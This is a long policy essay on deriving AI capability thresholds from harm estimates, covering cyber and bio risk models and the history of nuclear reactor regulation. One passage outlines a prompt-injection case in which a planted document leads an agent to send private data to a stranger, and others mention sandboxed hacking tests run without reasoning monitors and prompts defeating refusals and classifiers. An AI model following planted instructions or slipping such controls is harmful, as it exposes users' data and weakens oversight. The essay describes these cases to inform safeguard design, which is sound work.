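| Why this figure and not a higher or lower one | No reason |
| How to measure it, and how large the error may be | A definition and an example, but no margin of error |
| Who can change it, and what has changed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and a changelog records them |

Anthropic does well on the last item because its changelog lets outsiders see when and why the meaning of the threshold changed. SaferAI found this hard to trace in some other frameworks. Anthropic may have unpublished reasons for its figure. If publishing them would help competitors, it could share the reasons with an outside reviewer instead, as it did with its data on the pace of research.

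The missing reason for setting the threshold at 2 needn't involve the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months. In its example of a 9-fold yearly scale-up, models improve 3-fold between reports at the normal pace and 9-fold at double the pace. Suppose the company judged that a report stays useful only until models have improved 5-fold. A 5-fold improvement every six months is a 25-fold scale-up in a year, about 1.5 times the normal pace, so the threshold should be 1.5 instead of 2. A critic could dispute the 5-fold figure, and Anthropic could respond by lowering the threshold or by keeping it at 2 and publishing a report every four months.

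## Deriving a capability threshold from a risk estimate

A company could also work out a capability threshold from the harm it is willing to tolerate, as the engineers did for the pressure vessel. Anterola and colleagues, who compared the companies' cyber thresholds, set out a formula for this. They estimate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

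They make this estimate for a world without AI and again for a world where attackers can use a particular model. The difference is the harm the model adds. They add up the differences for all kinds of attack and multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, less than 1 if only vetted customers can use the model, and more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

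### An invented example

Suppose one kind of cyberattack has the following figures, all of them made up.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $225 million |

The model adds $125 million a year. If customer vetting blocked 90% of the harmful use, the factor would be 0.1 and the model would add $12.5 million a year.

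To get a threshold, the company runs the calculation backwards. Suppose it will tolerate an extra $50 million a year in losses from a public release, for a total of $150 million. If all 1,500 attempts succeeded, they would cost $7,500 million, so the success rate can be at most 150 ÷ 7,500 = 2.0%. If the company tolerates an extra $100 million instead, the limit rises to 200 ÷ 7,500, or about 2.7%.

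The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, and only the acceptance figure has changed. The engineers are therefore right that capability testing cannot produce the threshold without a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

The 2.0% limit is also the success rate without AI, so the 500 extra attempts would cause the full $50 million in tolerated harm even if the model made no attacker more skilled. A company that tolerated less than $50 million in added harm couldn't release this model publicly unless attackers succeeded less often than they did before AI. A limit on capability is useful only if capability accounts for enough of the added harm, which it doesn't in the published estimate for cybercrime.

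### The published estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public. They start from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

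They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones would succeed. That adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table gives their totals for all ten kinds of attack, which depend on the form of release and the true cost of cybercrime today.

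| Form of release | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
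| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that the law applies this figure to a single incident, whereas their totals are yearly and consist mostly of small crimes.

A capability test affects only part of the total. For attacks on large companies, they take the success rate from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. These attacks contribute $18 billion. A model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple, common crimes, and the estimates for those don't depend on the simulation. If *p* is the success rate in the simulation, the added harm from a public release, in billions of dollars, is

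49.9 + 30*p*.

A company that tolerated $60 billion in harm could work backwards to a success-rate limit of about 34%. With a tolerance of $1 billion, no success rate is low enough, because the test measures skill at breaking into networks, while most of the estimated harm comes from tricking people. A company would need a separate test of how much the model helps with phishing, and a way to estimate the number of crimes from the result.

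Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of these figures have little evidence behind them. They call their inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion, and they have no source for the release factors. They also report two estimates of the same success rate without resolving the discrepancy. The simulation gives 0.60, but multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, most of which come from an earlier study of ransomware, gives 0.084, about a seventh as much.

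They make two other choices that affect the total. They assume that AI gives no help to defenders, although they think defensive AI is most mature against phishing. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from phishing and other simple crimes, about $18 billion would remain. They also count only the harm from extra attempts, although their formula covers more. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rates to those of the new attempts, wherever those are higher, the added harm would grow by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

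The paper proposes that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once it completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget, because no model before 2026 had done so. This threshold is not derived from the harm estimate, and the paper says it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It is therefore an ordinary capability threshold with a well-explained rationale.

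It also has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But with the specified method, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25% at 95% confidence, so one lucky run can still trigger the safeguards. A model that succeeds 5% of the time, meanwhile, has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and passing as safe.

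### Asking experts what a test score means

The simulation at least resembles a real attack, but for most tests somebody has to judge what a score implies about real crimes. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain such judgements systematically in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

They imagined a criminal group that sends targeted phishing messages to a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the company's network, and steals data or demands a ransom. They broke this scenario into six parts, from the number of such groups to the damage per attack, and studied only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated that chance at 25% without AI.

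The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model. Each expert wrote down an estimate, talked it over in one of two discussion groups, and revised it.

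The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models available when the study appeared in March 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Such a model is no longer hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues give the best score on Cybench as about 93%, and they reject the test because it no longer separates the strongest models.

Within this wide range, the estimates split clearly by group. On the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both gave 38%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this good would help them greatly. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is little evidence that a model can help with real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

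The difference between the two groups' estimates could change a release decision. Suppose an attack like this causes $100 million of harm a year without AI, and AI affects only the malware step. Raising that step's chance of success from 25% to 38% would add $52 million a year. Raising it to the first group's average, just under 72%, would add about $187 million. A company that accepted up to $100 million of added harm a year could release the model under the second group's estimate but not the first's.

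Five experts are too few to settle which view is right. Murray and colleagues invited twenty, and seven finished the two-hour workshop, but two of those seven had misunderstood the question. Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the members talked before giving their final answers. In the first group, one expert raised an estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40% to 55% after the discussion. In the second, another wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to how realistic it was. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, since the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

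The study is still useful because it shows that the experts disagreed about whether puzzles matter. Harder puzzles wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, including uplift trials.

Simulating experts is one way to get more estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the source of the six-step procedure that Anterola and colleagues follow, describes having a language model answer as many different specialists and averaging the results. The checks on this method include whether the estimates rise with the difficulty of the test, whether they respond sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders, and how their trends compare with those of human experts. None of these checks compares an estimated probability with how often real attacks succeed. Averaging also can't remove errors that all the simulated experts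 share, and shared errors are likely when the same language model plays every expert.

### Bayesian networks and broad ranges

The formula uses a single success rate, but an attack's chance of success depends on the model, the attacker and the defences together. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends representing these connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that gives a probability for each state a variable can be in. The links specify how one variable affects the probabilities for another, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest.

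In one experiment, people clicked on 12% of ordinary phishing messages and 54% of messages that an automated AI system had researched and written. A very small Bayesian network could link who wrote a message to whether somebody clicks on it. If AI writes half of all phishing messages, the overall click rate is 33%, and there is an 82% chance that AI wrote any message somebody clicked on. If AI's share rises to 80%, the click rate rises to about 46%. If a regulator set the limit at a 40% click rate, AI's share would have to stay below two-thirds.

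Adding defences changes the result much more. In the same research, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If every company used it as a filter and it worked as well in practice, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would get through and be clicked, compared with 12% of ordinary messages without the filter. The real reduction would be smaller, because attackers would adapt and many companies wouldn't install the filter, but a threshold based only on how persuasively a model writes would not account for it.

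Jackson and colleagues draw a larger network for phishing as an illustration, but don't calculate a risk from it. They conclude that nobody yet has a standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Security companies, whose reports are a major source of figures on attacks, may also exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. Someone also has to keep revising the network, including its structure, as attackers change their methods. Jackson and colleagues say that, even with precise probabilities, deciding what is intolerable would be "a societal, not statistical, challenge", which is close to Starr's view of nuclear power.

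In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that precise figures aren't available. They adapt a method from nuclear power and spaceflight for estimating the chances and consequences of accidents. An assessor traces a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a document in the files that an AI agent consults, and the agent later retrieves it, follows its hidden instructions, and sends private data to a stranger. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity in broad ranges, typically a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions for each step.

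Broad ranges reflect uncertainty better than a single figure, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an event has a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. The assessor can reject the activity if the limit is 0.01 deaths a year and accept it if the limit is 100, but can't tell whether it meets a limit of 1.

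Wisakanto and colleagues prefer covering many risks roughly to analysing a few in depth. They argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense for deciding which dangers deserve attention first, but it is less suitable for setting a threshold, which requires choosing a specific level. Their method also leaves the acceptance criteria to whoever uses the results.

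### Where there are no attacks to count

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but decline to give a number. Almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, so there is no record to use for estimating the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Experts can still estimate all three, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks.

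The risk estimate divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the other five stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries, so the whole attack succeeds once in 2,000. A model that gave perfect help with planning could at most double that, to once in 1,000, because the attacker would still have to succeed at the five practical stages.

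This reassurance has two weaknesses. An attacker may have several ways to complete a stage, and needs only one to work. If each of three independent ways has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so an analyst who considered only one would underestimate the danger. AI design tools and automated laboratories may also make the practical stages easier, which would make the low estimate for those stages out of date.

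No existing test supplies the missing success rate. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that is still hard enough to distinguish new models, that several organisations have validated, and that covers all six stages, but they found none. Models already get top scores on the planning tests, and the best virology test covers only part of the work. Anthropic has run trials in which experts planned most of the process with a model's help, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results came without margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

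The margin of error in the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory is too wide to derive a capability threshold from. With everything else in the formula unchanged, the trial's 95% interval corresponds to a range from 76% less expected harm to 162% more.

An uncertain baseline makes the threshold even harder to set. In the survey about that trial, the middle half of the estimates for a very large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. Suppose society would tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual risk. A model could then stay within the limit while making such an outbreak 21 times as likely if the true baseline is 0.005%, but only 1.1 times as likely if it is 1%. A capability threshold suited to the lower baseline would be far too loose for the higher one.

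Anterola and colleagues therefore offer only a specification for a future threshold. It would apply when experts estimated that a model had raised the chance of a successful attack by some factor, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. They suggest 2 as an example, taken from Anthropic's trials. They don't connect this factor to a tolerable number of deaths, so the specification still lacks the link the engineers ask for.

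The proposal for automated AI research doesn't include a harm estimate. It sets the threshold at five times the normal pace of progress for three months, to fit what the companies already say. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its threshold and Anthropic's allow the same extra progress, because three months at five times the normal pace and a year at double the pace each add a year's worth. Mythos Preview came out at about 2.7 times the earlier pace, well below the threshold. The proposal makes the companies easier to compare, but agreement among them doesn't show that the level is safe.

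### Whether the uncertainty changes the decision

A very uncertain estimate can still settle a question if every plausible value is on the same side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues rely on this for their main conclusion. Their central estimate for releasing Mythos Preview to the public is 68 times the $1 billion benchmark, and it is still more than 13 times the benchmark when they use the lowest estimate of what cybercrime costs today. But this range allows only for uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet combined the errors in all the inputs, and their conclusion could fail if they have greatly overestimated the number of extra attacks.

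The finding that vetted access would be acceptable is much weaker. The central figure is $0.32 billion, so it would exceed the benchmark if vetting let through just over three times as much harm as they assume. They assume, without measurements, that vetting removes more than 99% of the harm. To check this, a company would have to measure how often criminals get past its identity checks, take over customers' accounts or steal the model. The calculation therefore shows that the strength of this safeguard is worth measuring, but no test of the model's abilities would reveal it.

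The uncertainty matters more when a company is setting a capability threshold. In the invented example, a tolerance of $100 million gave a maximum success rate of about 2.7%. If each successful attack costs $10 million instead of $5 million, both with and without AI, the maximum falls to 2.0%. If each costs $2.5 million, it rises to 4.0%. A test with ten attempts can't distinguish these rates, because a model with a 2% success rate will fail all ten attempts in 82% of tests, and one with a 4% rate will do so in 66%.

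The company could use a pessimistic value for each input, much as Solomon and Nelson wanted reactors to meet their limits at a stated level of confidence. But several pessimistic values together can make the threshold impossible to meet. If each success costs $10 million and AI leads to 2,000 attempts instead of 1,500, the maximum success rate is 1.5%, below the 2% that attackers achieve without any AI. No capability threshold would then make a public release acceptable, though the company could still reduce the number of attempts by limiting who has access.

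## Deterministic and risk-informed regulation in nuclear safety

A company that can't derive a usable threshold from a risk estimate could write fixed rules first, as nuclear regulators once did. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued its basic rules for licensing American reactors in 1956. Nobody completed a full estimate of a reactor's risk until the mid-1970s, and the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set no official goal for that risk until 1986. Meanwhile, companies built and ran dozens of reactors. Early nuclear regulation is probably the best precedent for regulating a dangerous technology before anybody knows the probabilities, and it partly supports each side in the dispute over AI.

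### One accident and one further failure

In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Wellock (2021) sums up the early approach as "the three D's": design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

A design-basis accident is an event that a plant must be able to withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe. The designer assumes it happens, however unlikely, and shows that the safety equipment would keep the consequences within fixed limits. Under the single-failure criterion, the designer also assumes that one component of that equipment fails at the same time.

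The current US rule on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, appears in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. In these reactors, water carries heat away from uranium fuel inside metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the cladding gets too hot. The owner must calculate the effects of breaks of different sizes and in different places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. In every case, the calculated cladding temperature must stay at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen it may give off, and the core must keep a shape that water can cool.

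Suppose the largest pipe breaks and one of the plant's two backup generators doesn't start, so half the emergency pumps have no power. If the owner calculates that the cladding would peak at 2,150 °F, the plant passes. If the calculated peak is 2,250 °F, the owner has to add pumps or run the reactor at lower power. Nobody has to estimate how often pipes break or generators fail.

Probability does enter the calculation itself. An owner who uses a realistic computer model must compare it with experiments and allow for its errors, so that there is a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits if the accident happened. The owner may instead use a method with features that the NRC prescribes. An owner who later finds an error that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days.

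Regulators limit the temperature and oxidation of a reactor's fuel cladding, although hot cladding does not itself harm anyone. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), they developed these limits as surrogates for keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. Cladding that gets too hot reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and if it shatters, the fuel may collapse into a heap. AI developers also base safety rules on proxies that are easier to measure than harm. But nuclear engineers can heat a piece of cladding in a laboratory and see when it breaks, which gives them a much firmer link between the proxy and the danger.

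Even a well-founded limit can become outdated. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found further ways for cladding to become brittle. The rule text in force in July 2026 still had the 2,200 °F limit and listed no amendment after 2007.

### How regulators chose the accidents

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes how regulators managed without probabilities. In the late 1940s, an AEC committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of a reactor's power in kilowatts, or 5 miles for a 250,000-kilowatt reactor. The committee admitted that it was this cautious because it knew so little.

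The formula soon failed at Hanford in Washington state, where the government made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The zones extended beyond the edge of the huge site. The government wouldn't give up the plutonium, so the committee asked the contractor, General Electric (GE), for "foolproof" safety devices, which GE never found.

For later reactors, designers and regulators drew up lists of "credible" accidents, judging likelihood without assigning numerical probabilities. A loss of outside electricity was considered credible, but a meteor strike, though possible, was not, so designers could ignore it.

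In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed calculating the probability of a reactor disaster by breaking it into a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the chance of each and combining them. Within eight months GE concluded that this wouldn't give realistic answers. Its staff couldn't think of every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't understand each other's fields.

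WASH-740, a 1957 AEC study, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the yearly chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor but added that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some experts refused to give an estimate because they thought it would lend credibility to the idea that the chance could be estimated.

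A contractor tried again for an update in 1965. From the small amount of operating data, it estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second method, which mixed data with judgement, gave between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶ years. The shorter of these intervals is 200,000 times as long as 500 years, and the longer is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC didn't publish the update.

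Experts also disagreed about how often single components fail. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that about once a year a typical reactor has a disturbance that requires an emergency shutdown. He estimated that the shutdown system fails about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year. GE put the chance of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called GE's figures "fake probabilities". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

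Nuclear engineers in the 1960s had alarming estimates of what an accident could do but no believable estimate of how likely one was. AI developers say they are in much the same position now.

### Why fixed accidents stopped being enough

Until 1966, regulators expected the containment building to keep the radioactive material inside in even the worst accident. Then they realised that a molten core might break through the containment in the larger reactors companies were planning. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that experts could no longer treat the consequences of the worst accident as zero and instead had to argue that such an accident was very improbable.

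AI developers have recently had to make a similar change, from arguing that a model can't cause a catastrophe to arguing that its safeguards are reliable.

The AEC responded by requiring more reliable equipment. Its 1965 draft design criteria had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure, but extended the single-failure criterion to more systems, including electric power and core cooling.

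A weakness of the single-failure criterion is that one cause can disable several components. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from maintenance mistakes that disable both, they fail together on at least 1 demand in 1,000. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect disabled the relays for emergency shutdown.

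In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. A plant needed full protection against an accident on the list but none against a slightly less credible one. He proposed considering the probability and consequences of every accident across the whole range. On a graph of probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released, he drew a line that no accident should cross, so small releases could happen fairly often but large ones only very rarely. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made the limit stricter for large releases. For example, a release ten times as large might have to be thirty times as rare, instead of ten times.

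### The Reactor Safety Study

Regulators needed probabilities they could trust to use such a line. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to lead the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. He and a team of nearly 60 people combined fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, with event trees, which follow an accident forwards as each safety system works or fails. For example, if a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails on 1 demand in 100, the core melts once in 100,000 years. If the containment then fails 1 time in 10, a large release happens once in a million years.

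The AEC wanted the study to provide reassurance as well as knowledge, and hoped it would make people forget the casualty figures in WASH-740. It approved the full project in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a serious accident. According to Wellock, that figure was "more judgment than method", since Rasmussen had done little of the analysis.

His team's draft of August 1974 put the yearly chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor, nearly 60 times the old figure, but found that most accidents would do less harm than people feared. It also found that the rupture of the largest pipe, the most important accident in the fixed rules, mattered less than small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause.

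This result supports the engineers who want AI companies to attempt risk estimates. The experts' confident guess was badly wrong, and they learned this by working through the sequences one at a time. The ranking of the dangers also proved more useful than the total.

Critics attacked the study's total and its presentation. The executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes and natural disasters, whose frequencies were far better known. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis. The group praised the methods but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. Rasmussen's team had looked at only two reactors, assumed they were running at full power, made optimistic assumptions about evacuation, and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. Lewis told the NRC in early 1979 that the uncertainties were too large for him to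 say anything useful about the safety of civilian reactors.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the peer review inadequate. It also warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically, but thought the study offered important insights.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after that statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A pump failed and the reactor shut down as it should have, but the backup pumps didn't work. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The controls indicated that the valve had closed. When steam made the main cooling pumps vibrate, the operators switched them off, and the fuel began to melt. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

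The emergency cooling rule already covered small leaks, but the single-failure criterion assumed only one further fault in the safety equipment. At Three Mile Island, several things went wrong together while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Designers could not guard against the operators' decisions by duplicating equipment.

The accident greatly improved the reputation of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. It mainly supported the study's ranking of what could go wrong, since one accident can't confirm a probability of 1 in 17,000. Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's review group, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

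The NRC then used probabilistic findings to improve its fixed rules. The study had shown, for instance, that a plant could have a serious accident if it lost both outside electricity and its own backup power. In 1988, 13 years after the study, the NRC issued a rule on such blackouts.

### The safety goals and Regulatory Guide 1.174

In 1986 the NRC stated how much risk it considered acceptable. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, summarises these safety goals, under which the risk from a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1% of the other risks people face. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, someone living near a plant should have at most a 1 in 2 million chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

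Engineers can't design directly for that figure, so the NRC uses two substitutes. The first is the yearly chance of damage to the core, which stands in for the risk of cancer deaths years later. The second is the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material before people can get away, which stands in for the risk of early deaths. If such a release gave a neighbour a 1 in 20 chance of dying soon afterwards, it could happen no more than once in 100,000 years to keep the neighbour's yearly risk to 1 in 2 million. The 1 in 20 figure is invented, but the real derivation is in an appendix to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024).

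In 1990 the NRC set stricter goals for new designs. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years, a large release should occur less than once in a million years, and the containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 10 core-damage accidents. The containment goal prevents designers from relying entirely on preventing core damage, because a reactor with no containment could still meet the release goal if its core almost never melted.

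In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC settled how it would combine the two approaches. It wanted its staff to use probabilistic assessment more, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach". A plant with a good result in a risk calculation would still have to meet the existing rules.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, applies this policy to owners who want to change an approved plant, for example by testing a valve less often. The change must comply with the existing rules unless the owner has asked for an exemption. The change must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects. Any increase in risk must be small, and the guide defines "small" in yearly probabilities per reactor.

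| The NRC's response | Added chance of core damage | Added chance of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total risk | Under 1 in 1 million | Under 1 in 10 million |
| Considers it only if the plant's total is low enough | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, with a total under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, with a total under 1 in 100,000 |
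| Doesn't normally consider it | Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in 1 million |

If a plant's yearly chance of core damage is 4 in 100,000, the NRC would consider a change that added 3 in a million, because the total would still be well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. It wouldn't normally consider a change that added 2 in 100,000, even though the total of 6 in 100,000 would also be below that limit.

The NRC considers both the increase in risk and the total risk. This avoids the problem with marginal risk in AI, where many companies can each add a little to a total that nobody limits. The guide also expects plant owners to track the combined effect of successive changes.

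The NRC describes the boundaries in the guide as "indicative" and reviews a proposal more closely as its figures approach them. It chose not to allow larger increases in risk, partly because the calculations are uncertain and partly because engineers keep discovering new safety problems, even in a mature industry.

### The new Part 53 rule

The latest version of this compromise is Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. In its 25 March announcement, the NRC (2026) called it the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still choose the older rules, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes.

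Under Part 53, every applicant must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, some other systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination. eCFR's *Analysis requirements* states that the applicant must still analyse design-basis accidents by deterministic methods, relying only on equipment classified as safety-related and on permitted human actions. The analysis must show "conservatively" that the plant meets its limits, including a radiation dose limit of 25 rem for a person at the edge of the exclusion area during any two hours after a release begins.

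For less likely or more complicated accidents, applicants must use risk measures and targets that the NRC finds acceptable. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives no figure for these targets. The guidance on them, NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), was still a draft for public comment in August. So even the nuclear regulator has left the acceptable level of risk out of its newest rule, although applicants can't get a licence until the NRC has accepted their targets.

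The details of Part 53 may not last. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC issued the rule during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, which it is carrying out under an executive order.

### The comparison with capability triggers

Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI evaluations with the risk limits that nuclear engineers developed. Comparing AI evaluations with design-basis rules is a different task. The nuclear rules and histories do not cover AI, so any lesson about AI drawn from them is an inference.

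In one respect the history favours AI developers. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the first nuclear risk analyses, made during the Cold War, "cemented societally accepted risk thresholds". For most of that period, American regulators had no official threshold. They licensed reactors by fixed rules for thirty years before they adopted the safety goals. Those rules gave plants emergency cooling, spare pumps and containment buildings. If the AEC had waited for reliable accident probabilities, it would either have stopped the industry for decades or let companies build without those protections.

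But a design-basis rule contains much more than a trigger. The table compares the emergency cooling rule with Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

| | Emergency cooling rule | CB-1 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Pipe breaks of every size up to the largest | A person with basic technical training seeks the model's help with a known weapon |
| Further failure | One component of the safety equipment | None |
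| Fixed limit | Temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, as signs that the core may become impossible to cool | Significant help from the model |
| What the owner or developer has to show | That the safeguards keep the reactor within the limits | Whether the model has the ability |
| Who can act on the result | The regulator, which can restrict the reactor's operation | The company |

The threshold describes a rough scenario, so it is closer to a design-basis accident than the strictest critics suggest. A test score by itself is further away, because a score of 0.81 on a virology task doesn't specify a sequence of events, limit any consequence or show that a safeguard would work. The closest nuclear equivalent to a test score is reactor power, which Teller's committee used to decide how far away people should live. Power was a reasonable measure of how much harm was possible, but regulators soon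 needed to know what would prevent that harm.

Developers assess their safeguards after a model crosses a threshold, but they have no agreed accident scenario that the safeguards must withstand and no fixed limit that the safeguards must meet.

A company could adopt both without estimating the probability of an attack. It might specify an attacker with a biology degree, three months and every publicly known way around the model's protections. It would assume that one safeguard, such as the classifier, had failed completely, and test whether the others kept the attacker from getting a full set of instructions. The company would have to choose the attacker by judgement, as the AEC chose its credible accidents, but other people could see the choice and argue for a stronger attacker.

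The same method would have been useful for OpenAI's hacking tests in July. A single-failure rule would have required the company to assume that the sandbox had failed and then show what else would stop the agents. OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on those tests.

AI safeguards would probably meet such a rule less convincingly than pumps do. Independent pumps rarely fail together, although one maintenance mistake can disable two of them. Similarly, one clever prompt might defeat both a model's trained refusals and its classifier, and attackers look for such weaknesses. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers for AI developers, whereas Part 53 doesn't require designers to protect a plant specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and separate rules cover physical security.

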